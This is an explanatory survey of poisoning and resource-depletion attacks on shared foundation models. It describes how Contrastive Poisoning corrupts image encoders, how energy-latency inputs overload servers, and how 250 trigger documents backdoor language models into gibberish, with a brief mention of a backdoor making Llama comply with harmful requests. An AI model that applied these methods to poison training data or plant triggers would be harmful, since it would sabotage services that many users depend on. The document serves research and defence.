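# Attacks on the Availability of Shared Foundation Models and the Services Built on Them

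## Shared feature extractors and what it means to lose them

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on broad data and other people reuse for many tasks. Most organisations cannot afford to train one, so a large company usually trains it and shares the result. Some companies release open-weight models, which let anyone download the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Others offer hosted models, keeping the parameters on their own servers and answering requests over the internet.

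Many applications use a foundation model as an encoder, or feature extractor. They give it an image or a text and get back a list of numbers that represents it, called the features or embedding. A small task-specific model, the head, turns the features into whatever the application needs, such as a prediction of whether a photograph shows a faulty weld. Any application built this way is called a downstream task. A hospital's image sorter and a shop's visual search may share only an encoder, but if that encoder becomes useless, slow or unreachable, both are affected at once.

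A system is available if its intended users can get useful service from it in time. An attacker can target availability at almost any point in a model's life, from the collection of training data to the moment a provider's servers answer a request.

### Training an encoder and a head

Developers have far more images than anyone could label, so self-supervised learning derives the training signal from the images themselves. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, explain this with SimCLR, a contrastive learning method. At each step, the training program draws N unlabelled images and makes two altered copies of each, for example by random cropping and colour distortion. The encoder f turns each copy into features, and a small auxiliary network g, used only during training, maps those features into the space where the program compares them.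 The training objective is for two copies of the same image to be similar in that space and copies of different images to be dissimilar.

For a copy i and its partner j, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s(i, k) is the similarity between the outputs for copies i and k, the sum runs over all the 2N copies except i itself, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. When i resembles its partner much more than it resembles anything else in the batch, the fraction is near 1 and the loss near 0. The program averages the loss over all 2N copies and adjusts f and g to lower the average.

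A small example shows why the second half of the requirement is needed. Suppose there are two photographs, hence four copies, and τ = 0.5. If a copy has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two, its loss is 0.34. If the encoder instead gives every picture identical features, copies of the same photograph match perfectly, but so do copies of different photographs. The fraction drops to one third, and the loss rises to log 3, about 1.10. For a batch of N images, the loss would be log(2N − 1). Such an encoder is useless because its output contains no information about the input.

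CLIP applies the same principle to images and text. OpenAI trained its pair of encoders on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, so that an image's features would resemble those of its own text and differ from those of other texts. An application can then sort pictures without labelled examples by encoding sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the one whose features are closest to the picture's.

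Where labels do exist, the application's developer runs a modest set of labelled images through the encoder and trains a head, made of one or a few linear layers, on the resulting features. A single-layer head computes Wz + b, where z is the list of features and training adjusts W and b. This gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The encoder's parameters stay frozen, so training the head takes little compute, but the head can use only the information in z. If cats and dogs get the same features, no choice of W and b will separate them, however many labels the developer collects.

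A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text so far. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit set by the operator.

### Two routes to losing an encoder

Computer security traditionally has three goals. Jia and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting information from unauthorised access, integrity as protecting it from unauthorised alteration, and availability as giving intended users timely access to a system. Of the ten problems they cover, six concern confidentiality (theft of an encoder's parameters, for instance) and three concern integrity. Only one concerns availability, and they give it three short paragraphs, in which they introduce the subject and outline two routes of attack.

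One attack is indiscriminate poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished encoder performs badly on inputs in general. Jia and colleagues reason that this leads to a loss of availability because "an ineffective encoder won't be used and is eventually unavailable to users".

An attacker could plausibly tamper with the training data, since developers scrape much of it from the open web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one method. Some training sets are distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. If the publisher of the list also supplies cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original files, anyone who downloads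 the data can detect the change. Hashes don't protect against material that was already malicious when the publisher compiled the list.

The other route is the resource-depletion attack, which makes a model use more computing power, energy or time than it should. Jia and colleagues suggest it could happen at two stages. During pre-training, poisoned data on the internet could make the encoder improve more slowly, so the developer would pay for a longer run. After release, carefully altered inputs could take the encoder longer to process.

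The chapter presented all this as a possibility and reported no experiments on encoders. Its evidence came from ordinary classifiers, where Hong and colleagues had crafted inputs that raised running time or energy use on small networked devices. Jia and colleagues called it an open question how to poison the pre-training data so that classifiers built on the encoder lost accuracy. Researchers have since demonstrated poisoning that spoils an encoder and inputs that slow one down.

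### The single point of failure

An encoder matters more than any one classifier because many applications depend on it. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a book-length report from Stanford University, compare the foundation model's place in security to that of an operating system. Applications adapted from one model inherit its weaknesses, so the model is a single point of failure for all of them and a prime target. Poisoned training data might affect every adapted application. A small change to an input that greatly changes the encoder's output features could transfer from one application to another. Tramèr, Kuditipudi and Li also raise the possibility of denial-of-service attacks on the company that hosts the model, which an attacker could make worse by sending inputs that require unusually large amounts of computation.

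A shared layer also allows one defence to protect everybody. The provider of a widely used model can spend far more on security than any single customer could, and if it defends successfully against poisoning or resource depletion, its customers' applications benefit. Operating systems, databases and web browsers involve the same trade-off. Sharing a model therefore means that failures will be correlated, but not necessarily frequent. A well-defended shared encoder could easily leave its users safer than a hundred badly defended private ones.

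Tramèr and colleagues report that an attacker may need to alter as few as two of 3 million training examples to poison a CLIP-style model. That figure is for a targeted attack, which changes the output only for inputs the attacker chooses. An attacker who wants to ruin a classifier for everyone can try label flipping, a simple method that gives training examples wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues note, however, that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples.

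How far a failure spreads also depends on how the model reaches its users. Every copy, downloaded or hosted, contains any flaw in the parameters. An overloaded server affects only the people who depend on it, so a company running its own copy of an open-weight encoder would be unaffected. But a provider can replace a faulty hosted model for all its customers at once, while nobody can recall downloaded copies.

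### Whether a useless encoder is an unavailable one

One objection to counting poisoning as an attack on availability is that a poisoned encoder still answers everyone on time. The fault is in the content of its answers, which makes it a failure of integrity. Tramèr and colleagues sort the attacks this way, with data poisoning under integrity and only resource depletion under availability. Vassilev, lead author of the NIST taxonomy, drew a similar line in a set of slides, where availability attacks disrupt timely and reliable access to a model and integrity attacks cause incorrect output. Even Jia and colleagues, who later place untargeted poisoning under availability, first discuss it among their integrity problems.

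The full NIST taxonomy is nevertheless consistent with the chapter. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services, and they list data poisoning among its causes. They count poisoning as an attack on availability if it degrades a model on all inputs, and as an attack on integrity if it affects a small set of chosen inputs. Backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, also count as attacks on integrity. The taxonomy's definition of an integrity violation requires outputs that serve the attacker's objective, and someone who wrecks an encoder for every task isn't seeking any particular wrong output.

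The March 2025 edition is the current final version. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 that focuses on attacks against agentic systems, and is taking comments on it until 18 December.

One of the oldest cases in the taxonomy shows why breadth is a sensible test. Nelson and colleagues got a spam filter to train on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to flag legitimate mail as spam. A person whose real mail keeps going to the spam folder will switch the filter off, so the attack makes the filter unavailable, even though each wrongly flagged message, taken alone, could be classed as an integrity failure.

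Attacks on language models provide a clearer example. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a document the model reads contains hidden instructions to begin each sentence with the end-of-text marker, so the system returns an empty reply. Because the reply arrives promptly, a definition of availability that required only timely access would count this service as available. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to keep the word "useful" in the definition.

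The chapter's claim holds if the damage is large enough that users or operators notice it and stop using the encoder. They usually can notice indiscriminate poisoning because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, it causes a large drop in the standard performance measures, such as accuracy, that developers already monitor. An operator who sees the drop withdraws the model or never deploys it, and the service is then unavailable until the operator restores an older encoder or trains a new one. If nobody notices, the heads keep producing wrong answers and people keep acting on them, which is an integrity failure and probably the worse of the two outcomes.

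The threshold also varies by task. If a poisoned encoder lowered the accuracy of every classifier built on it from 95% to 80%, a photo album that sorts holiday pictures would be less accurate but still usable, while a clinic's screening tool would have to be shut down. Average accuracy across tasks is therefore not enough alone to determine how much availability an attack has destroyed.

### How costly requests crowd out ordinary ones

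Resource depletion is an attack on availability under any definition, because it delays responses. Vassilev and colleagues call the version aimed at deployed models an energy-latency attack and note that it needs only black-box access, meaning that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but cannot read the model's parameters (white-box access includes the parameters). The attack harms other users because their requests run on the same machines, and a modest number of inputs that need a lot of computation can use up the shared capacity.

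The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. The amplification factor A is the cost of processing an attack input divided by the cost of an ordinary one. Suppose all requests used to cost the same, and a share p of them now consists of attack inputs. The ordinary requests contribute 1 − p of the former load and the attack inputs contribute pA, so the total load becomes

1 − p + pA = 1 + p(A − 1)

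times what it was. If 1% of requests are attack inputs and each costs 50 times the normal amount, the load is 1 + 0.01 × 49 = 1.49 times normal. A service that had been running at 70% of its capacity would now need 104% of it.

A load four per cent over capacity creates a backlog that keeps growing. Suppose the servers can complete work equal to 1,000 ordinary requests per second and now receive about 1,043. The backlog grows by 43 every second. After ten minutes, a new request waits roughly 26 seconds before the servers start on it, whether it comes from the attacker or an ordinary user. The wait keeps growing until the attack stops or the operator intervenes.

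The result depends heavily on the amplification factor, A. A service already running at 70% of capacity becomes overloaded once p(A − 1) exceeds 0.43. Attack inputs therefore need to make up just under 0.9% of requests if A is 50, but 43% if A is 2. An attack that needs 43% of requests is close to an ordinary traffic flood, and the attacker gains little from crafting the inputs.

The formula assumes that attack inputs replace ordinary ones. If they instead add 1% to normal traffic, the multiplier is 1.50 rather than 1.49. More seriously, the formula leaves out the operator's response. The operator can add servers, limit how many requests each user sends, or cap the work done for each request. The cap acts most directly on the attack because it limits A, but it also cuts off legitimate users whose requests need more work than it allows.

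## Poisoned training images that spoil an encoder for every task

Jia and colleagues (2021) left open the question of how to poison an encoder's training data so that classifiers built on the encoder lose accuracy. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) presented the first effective method. The attack, Contrastive Poisoning, changes the training images too slightly for people to notice. An encoder trained on the altered images produces poor features, and a head built on those features performs badly even if its own training data is clean.

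Researchers mostly present this kind of poisoning as a way to protect data. A hospital that publishes X-rays, for instance, could alter them first so that nobody can train a useful model on them without permission. A saboteur could use the same technique, but usually controls only a small part of the data a developer collects, whereas the hospital can alter every image in its dataset.

### Why poisons made for labelled training fail

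Earlier attacks on deep networks targeted supervised learning, where every training image has a label. The attacker adds a faint pattern to each image, similar within a class and different between classes. The network can then learn to predict the label from the pattern, called a shortcut, instead of from the content of the picture. Clean test images lack the patterns, so accuracy on them collapses. He and colleagues tried two such poisons on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 very small pictures in ten classes. Adversarial Poisoning cut supervised accuracy to 8.7%, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing, and Unlearnable Examples cut it to 19.9%.

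Contrastive learning uses no labels, and its loss compares individual images, not classes. A pattern shared by all the cat pictures doesn't distinguish one from another, so learning it does little to lower the loss. When SimCLR encoders were trained on images with the same two poisons and their heads on clean images, accuracy was 81.5% and 91.3%, compared with 91.8% without poisoning.

### How Contrastive Poisoning works

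The attacker can change the training images but not the developer's choice of network, its starting parameters or the training procedure. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this limit as ε = 8/255.

Ideally, the attacker would search for the perturbations that lead to the lowest downstream accuracy. That would mean training a complete encoder and head to test each candidate, which is far too expensive. He and colleagues solve an easier problem instead:

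minimise over θ and δ: E[ L(f_θ; x₁ + δ(x₁), …, x_B + δ(x_B)) ], with every |δ| ≤ ε

Here f_θ is an encoder with parameters θ, the x's are a batch of B clean images, δ(x) is the perturbation added to image x, and L is the contrastive loss. The attacker minimises the same loss as the developer because, if the perturbations alone are enough to make the loss small, training has little left to correct and the encoder need not learn to represent what the pictures show. The objective does not include downstream accuracy.

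The attacker's program alternates between training its own encoder and adjusting the perturbations for 600 rounds. In each round, it first updates the encoder 100 times with the perturbations fixed. It then fixes the encoder and goes through 100 batches of images, adjusting the perturbations in five steps per batch. Each step moves every colour value by 0.8 in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the program caps the total change at 8. Alternating exposes the perturbations to an encoder at many stages of training, as will happen when the developer trains one. For CIFAR-10, this took 8 to 12 hours on four graphics processors, about as long as training the victim's encoder.

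The encoder receives only randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of x + δ(x), and noise computed without accounting for these alterations may not survive them. The program therefore has to calculate how changing an original pixel affects the loss after the alterations. If a brightness change multiplies every value by r, raising the original value by 1 raises the altered value by r. A pixel that a crop removes has no effect on that copy. He et al. show that all the usual alterations have derivatives of this kind, so the program can use the chain rule to trace the loss back to the original pixels.

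MoCo and BYOL, two other contrastive methods, add a further complication. They send one copy of an image through the main encoder and the other through a momentum encoder, which is a slowly updated copy of the main one. After each training step its parameters ξ become

ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ

with m = 0.99 for MoCo and 0.999 for BYOL in these experiments. Ordinary training sends no gradients back through the momentum encoder. An attacker who follows that convention misses part of the effect of the noise, since both copies contain it. When He and colleagues sent gradients through both encoders, accuracy under attack fell from 74.8% to 55.1% for MoCo and from 79.9% to 59.6% for BYOL.

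Those figures are for sample-wise poison, which gives each image its own perturbation and needs no labels. In a class-wise version, all images in a class share one perturbation, so the attacker must know each image's class.

### How much accuracy the encoder loses

To measure the damage, He and colleagues trained an encoder on 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, froze it, trained a linear head on clean labelled images and tested the result on 10,000 clean ones. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 44.9%, MoCo's from 91.8% to 55.1% and BYOL's from 92.2% to 56.9%. The BYOL result comes from the class-wise attack, which uses labels; the best attack without labels lowered BYOL's accuracy to 59.6%. Random noise of the same size left SimCLR at 90.4%, so the design of the perturbations causes the damage.

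He and colleagues also trained new heads on the poisoned SimCLR encoder using clean images from other datasets, which is a more telling test for a shared encoder. Accuracy was 16.7% instead of 47.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 43.1% instead of 78.2% on STL-10, which has ten. The losses were smaller when the encoder was trained on poisoned ImageNet-100, a set of about 130,000 larger photographs. Accuracy then fell from 72.5% to 59.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.0% to 67.8% on STL-10.

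None of these encoders was completely useless. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on a ten-class task, so an encoder that supports 44.9% still captures something about the pictures. But few operators would keep using it when a clean one supports over 90%.

He and colleagues also found that the poison mainly creates a shortcut for alignment, the part of the contrastive loss that rewards giving copies of one image similar features. The other part, uniformity, rewards spreading different images apart. Two copies of a poisoned image had almost identical features, while two copies of a clean image could be as far apart as a cosine distance of 1, which is a similarity of 0. In the four-copy example from the previous section, a copy with similarity 1 to its partner and 0 to the others has a loss of 0.24. If its similarity to its partner were also 0, the loss would be 1.10, the same as for an encoder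 that gives every image identical features. A developer who watched only the training loss would therefore think the run was healthy, but a test on clean labelled images would reveal the problem.

The attacker may not know which contrastive method the developer will use, and a wrong guess can be expensive. This table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for different combinations:

| Poison | SimCLR victim | MoCo victim | BYOL victim |
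|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise, made with SimCLR | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| Sample-wise, made with MoCo | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| Sample-wise, made with BYOL | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| Class-wise, made with BYOL | 60.7 | 61.8 | 56.9 |

The poison that most harms SimCLR does little harm to the other two methods. An attacker who doesn't know which method will be used would do better with class-wise noise made with BYOL, provided labels are available. The choice of network matters less. Noise made with ResNet-18, a small image network, reduced SimCLR's accuracy to between 35.1% and 49.1% on five architectures.

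Other laboratories have had mixed results with the same attack. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, measured 38.7% for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, slightly worse for the victim than the original figure. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, measured 73.08%. The attack does harm in all three papers, but the wide gap suggests that its strength depends on implementation details.

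### Later poisons

Wang and colleagues wanted a poison that would work against both supervised and contrastive training and take less time to make. They adapted the older supervised attacks by applying contrastive learning's strong image alterations while calculating the perturbations. One of their attacks, AUE, took 2.7 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with 48 hours for Contrastive Poisoning. It lowered SimCLR's accuracy to 52.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.8% to 5.2% on ImageNet-100. The attack was much weaker under tighter pixel limits. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy was 84.8% when AUE could change each colour value by at most 2, and 70.1% when it could change each by at most 4.

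In these tests, however, the head was also trained on poisoned images. When Wang and colleagues trained heads on clean images instead, AUE and the other attacks derived from supervised learning did less damage, whereas Contrastive Poisoning did about as much as before. An encoder poisoned with AUE therefore still extracts useful information from clean images, but the head has been fitted to the features of poisoned ones. The head's training data probably also explains why Adversarial Poisoning left SimCLR at 81.5% in the tests by He and colleagues and at 41.5% to 48.4% in those by Wang and colleagues. This matters for a shared encoder because its users bring their own data, so an attack that fails when the head is trained on clean data will not affect all of them.

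Huang and colleagues used filters instead of added noise. Their method blurs all the images in a class with that class's own random filter, so the attacker has to know the classes. A second filter then restores most of the sharpness. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 90.55% to 43.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.96% to 9.30% on ImageNet-100.

CLIP-style models need a different approach because they learn from images paired with captions. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found that image noise alone worked poorly, since captions vary too much for a model to link the noise to any one of them. They put the same short string of words before every caption and optimised the words together with the noise. Models trained on the result matched images to captions at roughly half the rate of random guessing. To save computing time, Liu and colleagues trained a simpler model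 on a small dataset. A repeated string of words would also be easier to spot than a faint change in pixels.

More recently, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that starting from pre-trained parameters protects a classifier from many older poisons, and they designed a new poison, BAIT, that overcomes this protection. However, BAIT corrupts the supervised adaptation of a sound model, not the pre-training of a shared encoder.

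### How much of the data an attacker must alter

The main weakness of Contrastive Poisoning as a means of sabotage is that the headline results come from altering 100% of the training images. He and colleagues also tried smaller shares with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained encoders on the clean images alone, leaving the poisoned ones out. Accuracy is again in per cent:

| Share of images poisoned | Trained on all images | Trained on the clean images only |
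|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9 | – |
| 90% | 59.1 | 70.6 |
| 80% | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| 50% | 83.7 | 85.2 |
| 20% | 88.1 | 87.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| 5% | 89.6 | 89.5 |

When half the images were poisoned, accuracy was 8.1 points below the 91.8% reached with entirely clean images. Only 1.5 points of that loss came from the poison itself. The rest would have occurred if the poisoned half had been missing. When 20% or less of the images were poisoned, the poison had no clear effect.

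The difference between the two columns is the right measure of the harm an outsider can do by adding images to a developer's collection. The developer still has the clean images, so the attacker can lower the score by at most that difference. To lower it by 11.5 points, the attacker would have to contribute nine poisoned images for every clean one.

Later attacks still have this weakness. When Wang and colleagues tested AUE against SimCLR, the model's accuracy rose from 52.4% with every image poisoned to 69.7% with 5% of the images left clean, and to 79.7% with 20% clean. Huang and colleagues tested partial poisoning only with supervised training, where accuracy rose from 10.39% with every image poisoned to 85.70% with 20% clean.

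Real pre-training sets are much larger. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes three widely used ways of building them. LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web, DataComp starts from a pool of 12.8 billion, and the developers of the DINOv2 encoder selected 142 million images from 1.2 billion candidates. Poisoning half of LAION-5B would mean altering about 2.9 billion images. Even poisoning half of the DINOv2 set would mean altering 71 million, and the attacker would have to get them through the selection process.

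The best-known estimate of how much training data an outsider can control is far below this. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, calculated that buying about $60 worth of expired web domains would have given them control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million image-text pairs. A richer attacker could buy more domains, but the supply is limited, and 0.01% is 500 times less than the 5% at which Contrastive Poisoning already had no visible effect. Attacks with narrower aims can work with much less poisoned data. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that the attacker controls at most 0.5% of the training set.

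For these reasons, a stranger is unlikely to be able to ruin a web-scale encoder by uploading pictures. The more realistic threats come from people who control a whole collection, such as an employee who prepares the training data or a supplier of medical or satellite images. A specialised encoder trained on one supplier's pictures is much more exposed than a general one. None of the experiments with these attacks on image encoders used more than about 130,000 images, so it is uncertain how the effect changes at a billion.

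### Defences

He et al. tested several defences with SimCLR on fully poisoned CIFAR-10. Against sample-wise poison, slightly blurring the training images or cutting a square out of each one did little, raising accuracy from 44.9% to 47.8% and 47.7% respectively. Strong random noise raised it to 73.6%. Class-wise poison was more fragile, and even weak random noise brought accuracy back to 90.3%.

Adversarial training did better. It perturbs the images during training and penalises the encoder if its features change much, so small patterns lose most of their influence. Accuracy recovered to 79.3% against sample-wise poison and 82.3% against class-wise poison. He and colleagues write that adversarial training cannot defend against their attack, which seems too harsh given that it recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the sample-wise version. It takes extra computation and usually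 lowers accuracy on clean data.

He and colleagues' own defence, matrix completion, worked best, with 85.6% and 88.2%. It deletes each pixel with a probability of one in four, then estimates the missing values from the rest. It does this by treating the picture as a matrix, breaking it into component patterns ranked by strength, and discarding the weaker half. This preserves the picture's broad shapes but removes much of the fine-grained noise. They did not test poison designed to withstand the defence. An attacker who already calculates gradients through crops and colour changes might be able to do the same for matrix completion.

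Defenders can also clean the images with a generative model before training. Wang and colleagues tested AVATAR, which uses a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) to strip out perturbations. It raised SimCLR's accuracy under AUE from 52.4% to 83.1%, slightly above the 80.9% from adversarial training. Both fall short of the 91.3% from training on clean data.

Gupta and Passerone propose screening the data before pre-training. Their detector passes each image through ImageBind, an existing pre-trained encoder, and a conventional classifier then labels the resulting features as clean or poisoned. They trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on 176,200 images from three datasets, with three types of attack. A support vector machine, which separates two groups by finding the widest gap between them, performed best. The classifiers learn from examples of known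 attacks, so a new attack may require a new detector. They designed the system so that operators can add detectors.

Screening for indiscriminate poison would help most when most of the data is poisoned. In experiments by He and colleagues, removing every poisoned image would have gained 11.5 points when 90% of the images were poisoned and nothing when 20% were. Developers of web-scale encoders have better reason to screen for backdoors, which work when a much smaller share of the data is poisoned.

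### Poison that slows training down

Jia and colleagues also suggested that uploaded poison could slow pre-training. Contrastive Poisoning does not, because it makes the training loss fall easily, and a developer who went by the loss would have no reason to extend the run.

The closest experimental evidence concerns the order of the data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, slowed the training of classifiers without changing a single image. Training normally processes data in small random batches and adjusts the parameters after each one. If θ₁ is the starting point, η the step size and L_j the loss on batch j, then after N batches the parameters are approximately

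θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇L_j(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L_j(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁)

The first sum doesn't depend on the order of the batches, but the double sum does, because it combines each batch with those before it. Random ordering keeps the double sum from pushing consistently in a harmful direction, and an attacker who chooses the order can remove that protection.

The attacker's code sits between the stored data and the training program. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), it only observes the images and trains a small model of its own on them. It then uses that model to rank the images by loss and delivers them in a chosen order, such as easiest to hardest. The code needs no access to the developer's model.

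To test the effect on training time, Shumailov and colleagues manipulated the order of a CIFAR-10 classifier's training data in the tenth epoch only and left it random in the others. When they sorted the batches from low to high loss, accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. Batches that each contained a single class did the most damage, which lasted for more than 90 epochs. An attacker who keeps interfering can prevent learning almost entirely. When the attack rearranged individual images across batches in every epoch after the first, the classifier's accuracy never exceeded about 30%, compared with 90.51% in normal training.

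These were supervised classifiers. No published work appears to show anyone slowing the pre-training of an encoder, either by uploading poisoned images or by reordering its data. Reordering might well work, since a contrastive loss depends on which images are compared within a batch, but this is conjecture. It would also require a different attacker from the one Jia and colleagues imagined, who uploads pictures to the web and cannot control the order in which a developer's machines read them. The attacker would need to compromise the storage system, the operating system or the data-loading software. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select their batches came from.

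## 250 documents that teach a language model to output gibberish

Poison that damages an encoder on every input has to make up most of the training set. A backdoor needs far less poison, because the model only has to fail when a chosen trigger appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to make language models of very different sizes produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, or Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

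### Training 72 poisoned models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to see whether more clean data would dilute the poison. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

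A poisoned document contains a passage of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and a long run of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Because those tokens are random, a model trained on such documents can do no better than treat every token as about equally likely after the trigger. Once it has learned this, it will generate random text whenever the trigger appears in its input.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of T tokens, it is

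exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Gibberish has a high perplexity because none of its tokens is predictable.

Each model continued 300 test passages, once with the trigger appended and once without. The attack had worked if perplexity was much higher with the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the text was already visibly damaged when perplexity rose by 50.

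### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise was about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the other three. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably on any model.

The charts show that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models behaved normally until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The backdoor then appeared, and perplexity climbed steeply. The smallest model needed somewhat more documents. This is consistent with the failure of the attacks that used only 100 poisoned documents, because those runs ended before the models reached that point.

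The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Divided by 260 billion, that is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. The last column shows how many documents of the same length that would take:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
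|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Larger models are probably easier targets if attackers need a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training set. The attacker's work stays the same as the training set grows, and a developer who collects more of the web gives the attacker more places to put the documents. If attackers needed a fixed share, their work would grow with the training set, and larger models would be safer.

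Clean data protected the image encoders in the previous section much better, probably because the encoder learned something from every clean image that counteracted the poison. A rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean text does almost nothing to counteract what the model learns about the phrase from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

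Experiments on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, show why the title says "near-constant". Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The success rate approximately followed

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. The rate depends on the product of 0.86^β and log n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies log n by 5/3, and about 3.4 more poisoned examples are enough to cancel that out. So a hundred times as much data requires only three or four more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

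Models now in use train on far more than 260 billion tokens. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, which included harmless poison from the UK AI Security Institute. Two triggers made the models switch from English to French or German in 90% to 99% of tests, so a backdoor can survive dilution in trillions of tokens. But each trigger appeared in 25,600 samples, about a hundred times as many as in the 250-document attack, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

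More complicated behaviour may also require more poisoned documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns, for example, against concluding from the gibberish result that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

### What survives further training

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers usually train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often then on pairs of better and worse answers, using a method such as direct preference optimisation. A backdoor planted during pre-training affects the public only if it survives these stages.

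Zhang, Rando and colleagues introduced the gibberish attack in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) and tested whether it survives later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. After both later stages, the models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. Without the trigger, their output was indistinguishable from that of clean models, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. A second backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

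Every model in that study trained on the same amount of text, so the results could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents mattered. The attack needed roughly the same amount of poisoned text in both studies. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish attack clearly worked and persisted when 0.001% of the training data, or a million tokens, was poisoned, but not at a tenth of that. In the later study, 420,000 tokens were enough, but 168,000, the equivalent of 100 documents, were too few.

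Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic later training, so it is unknown whether the 250-document backdoor would survive it. Their 2025 poison was not written as chats, a format that may have helped Zhang and colleagues' poison carry over to a chatbot.

The later study did test persistence with a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, switch from English to German. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Fine-tuning on up to 2,000 German questions with English answers then cut its success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a hosted OpenAI model that had acquired a similar backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the defender because the examples trained the models against answering in German, which was the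 behaviour the backdoor produced. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that target it so precisely.

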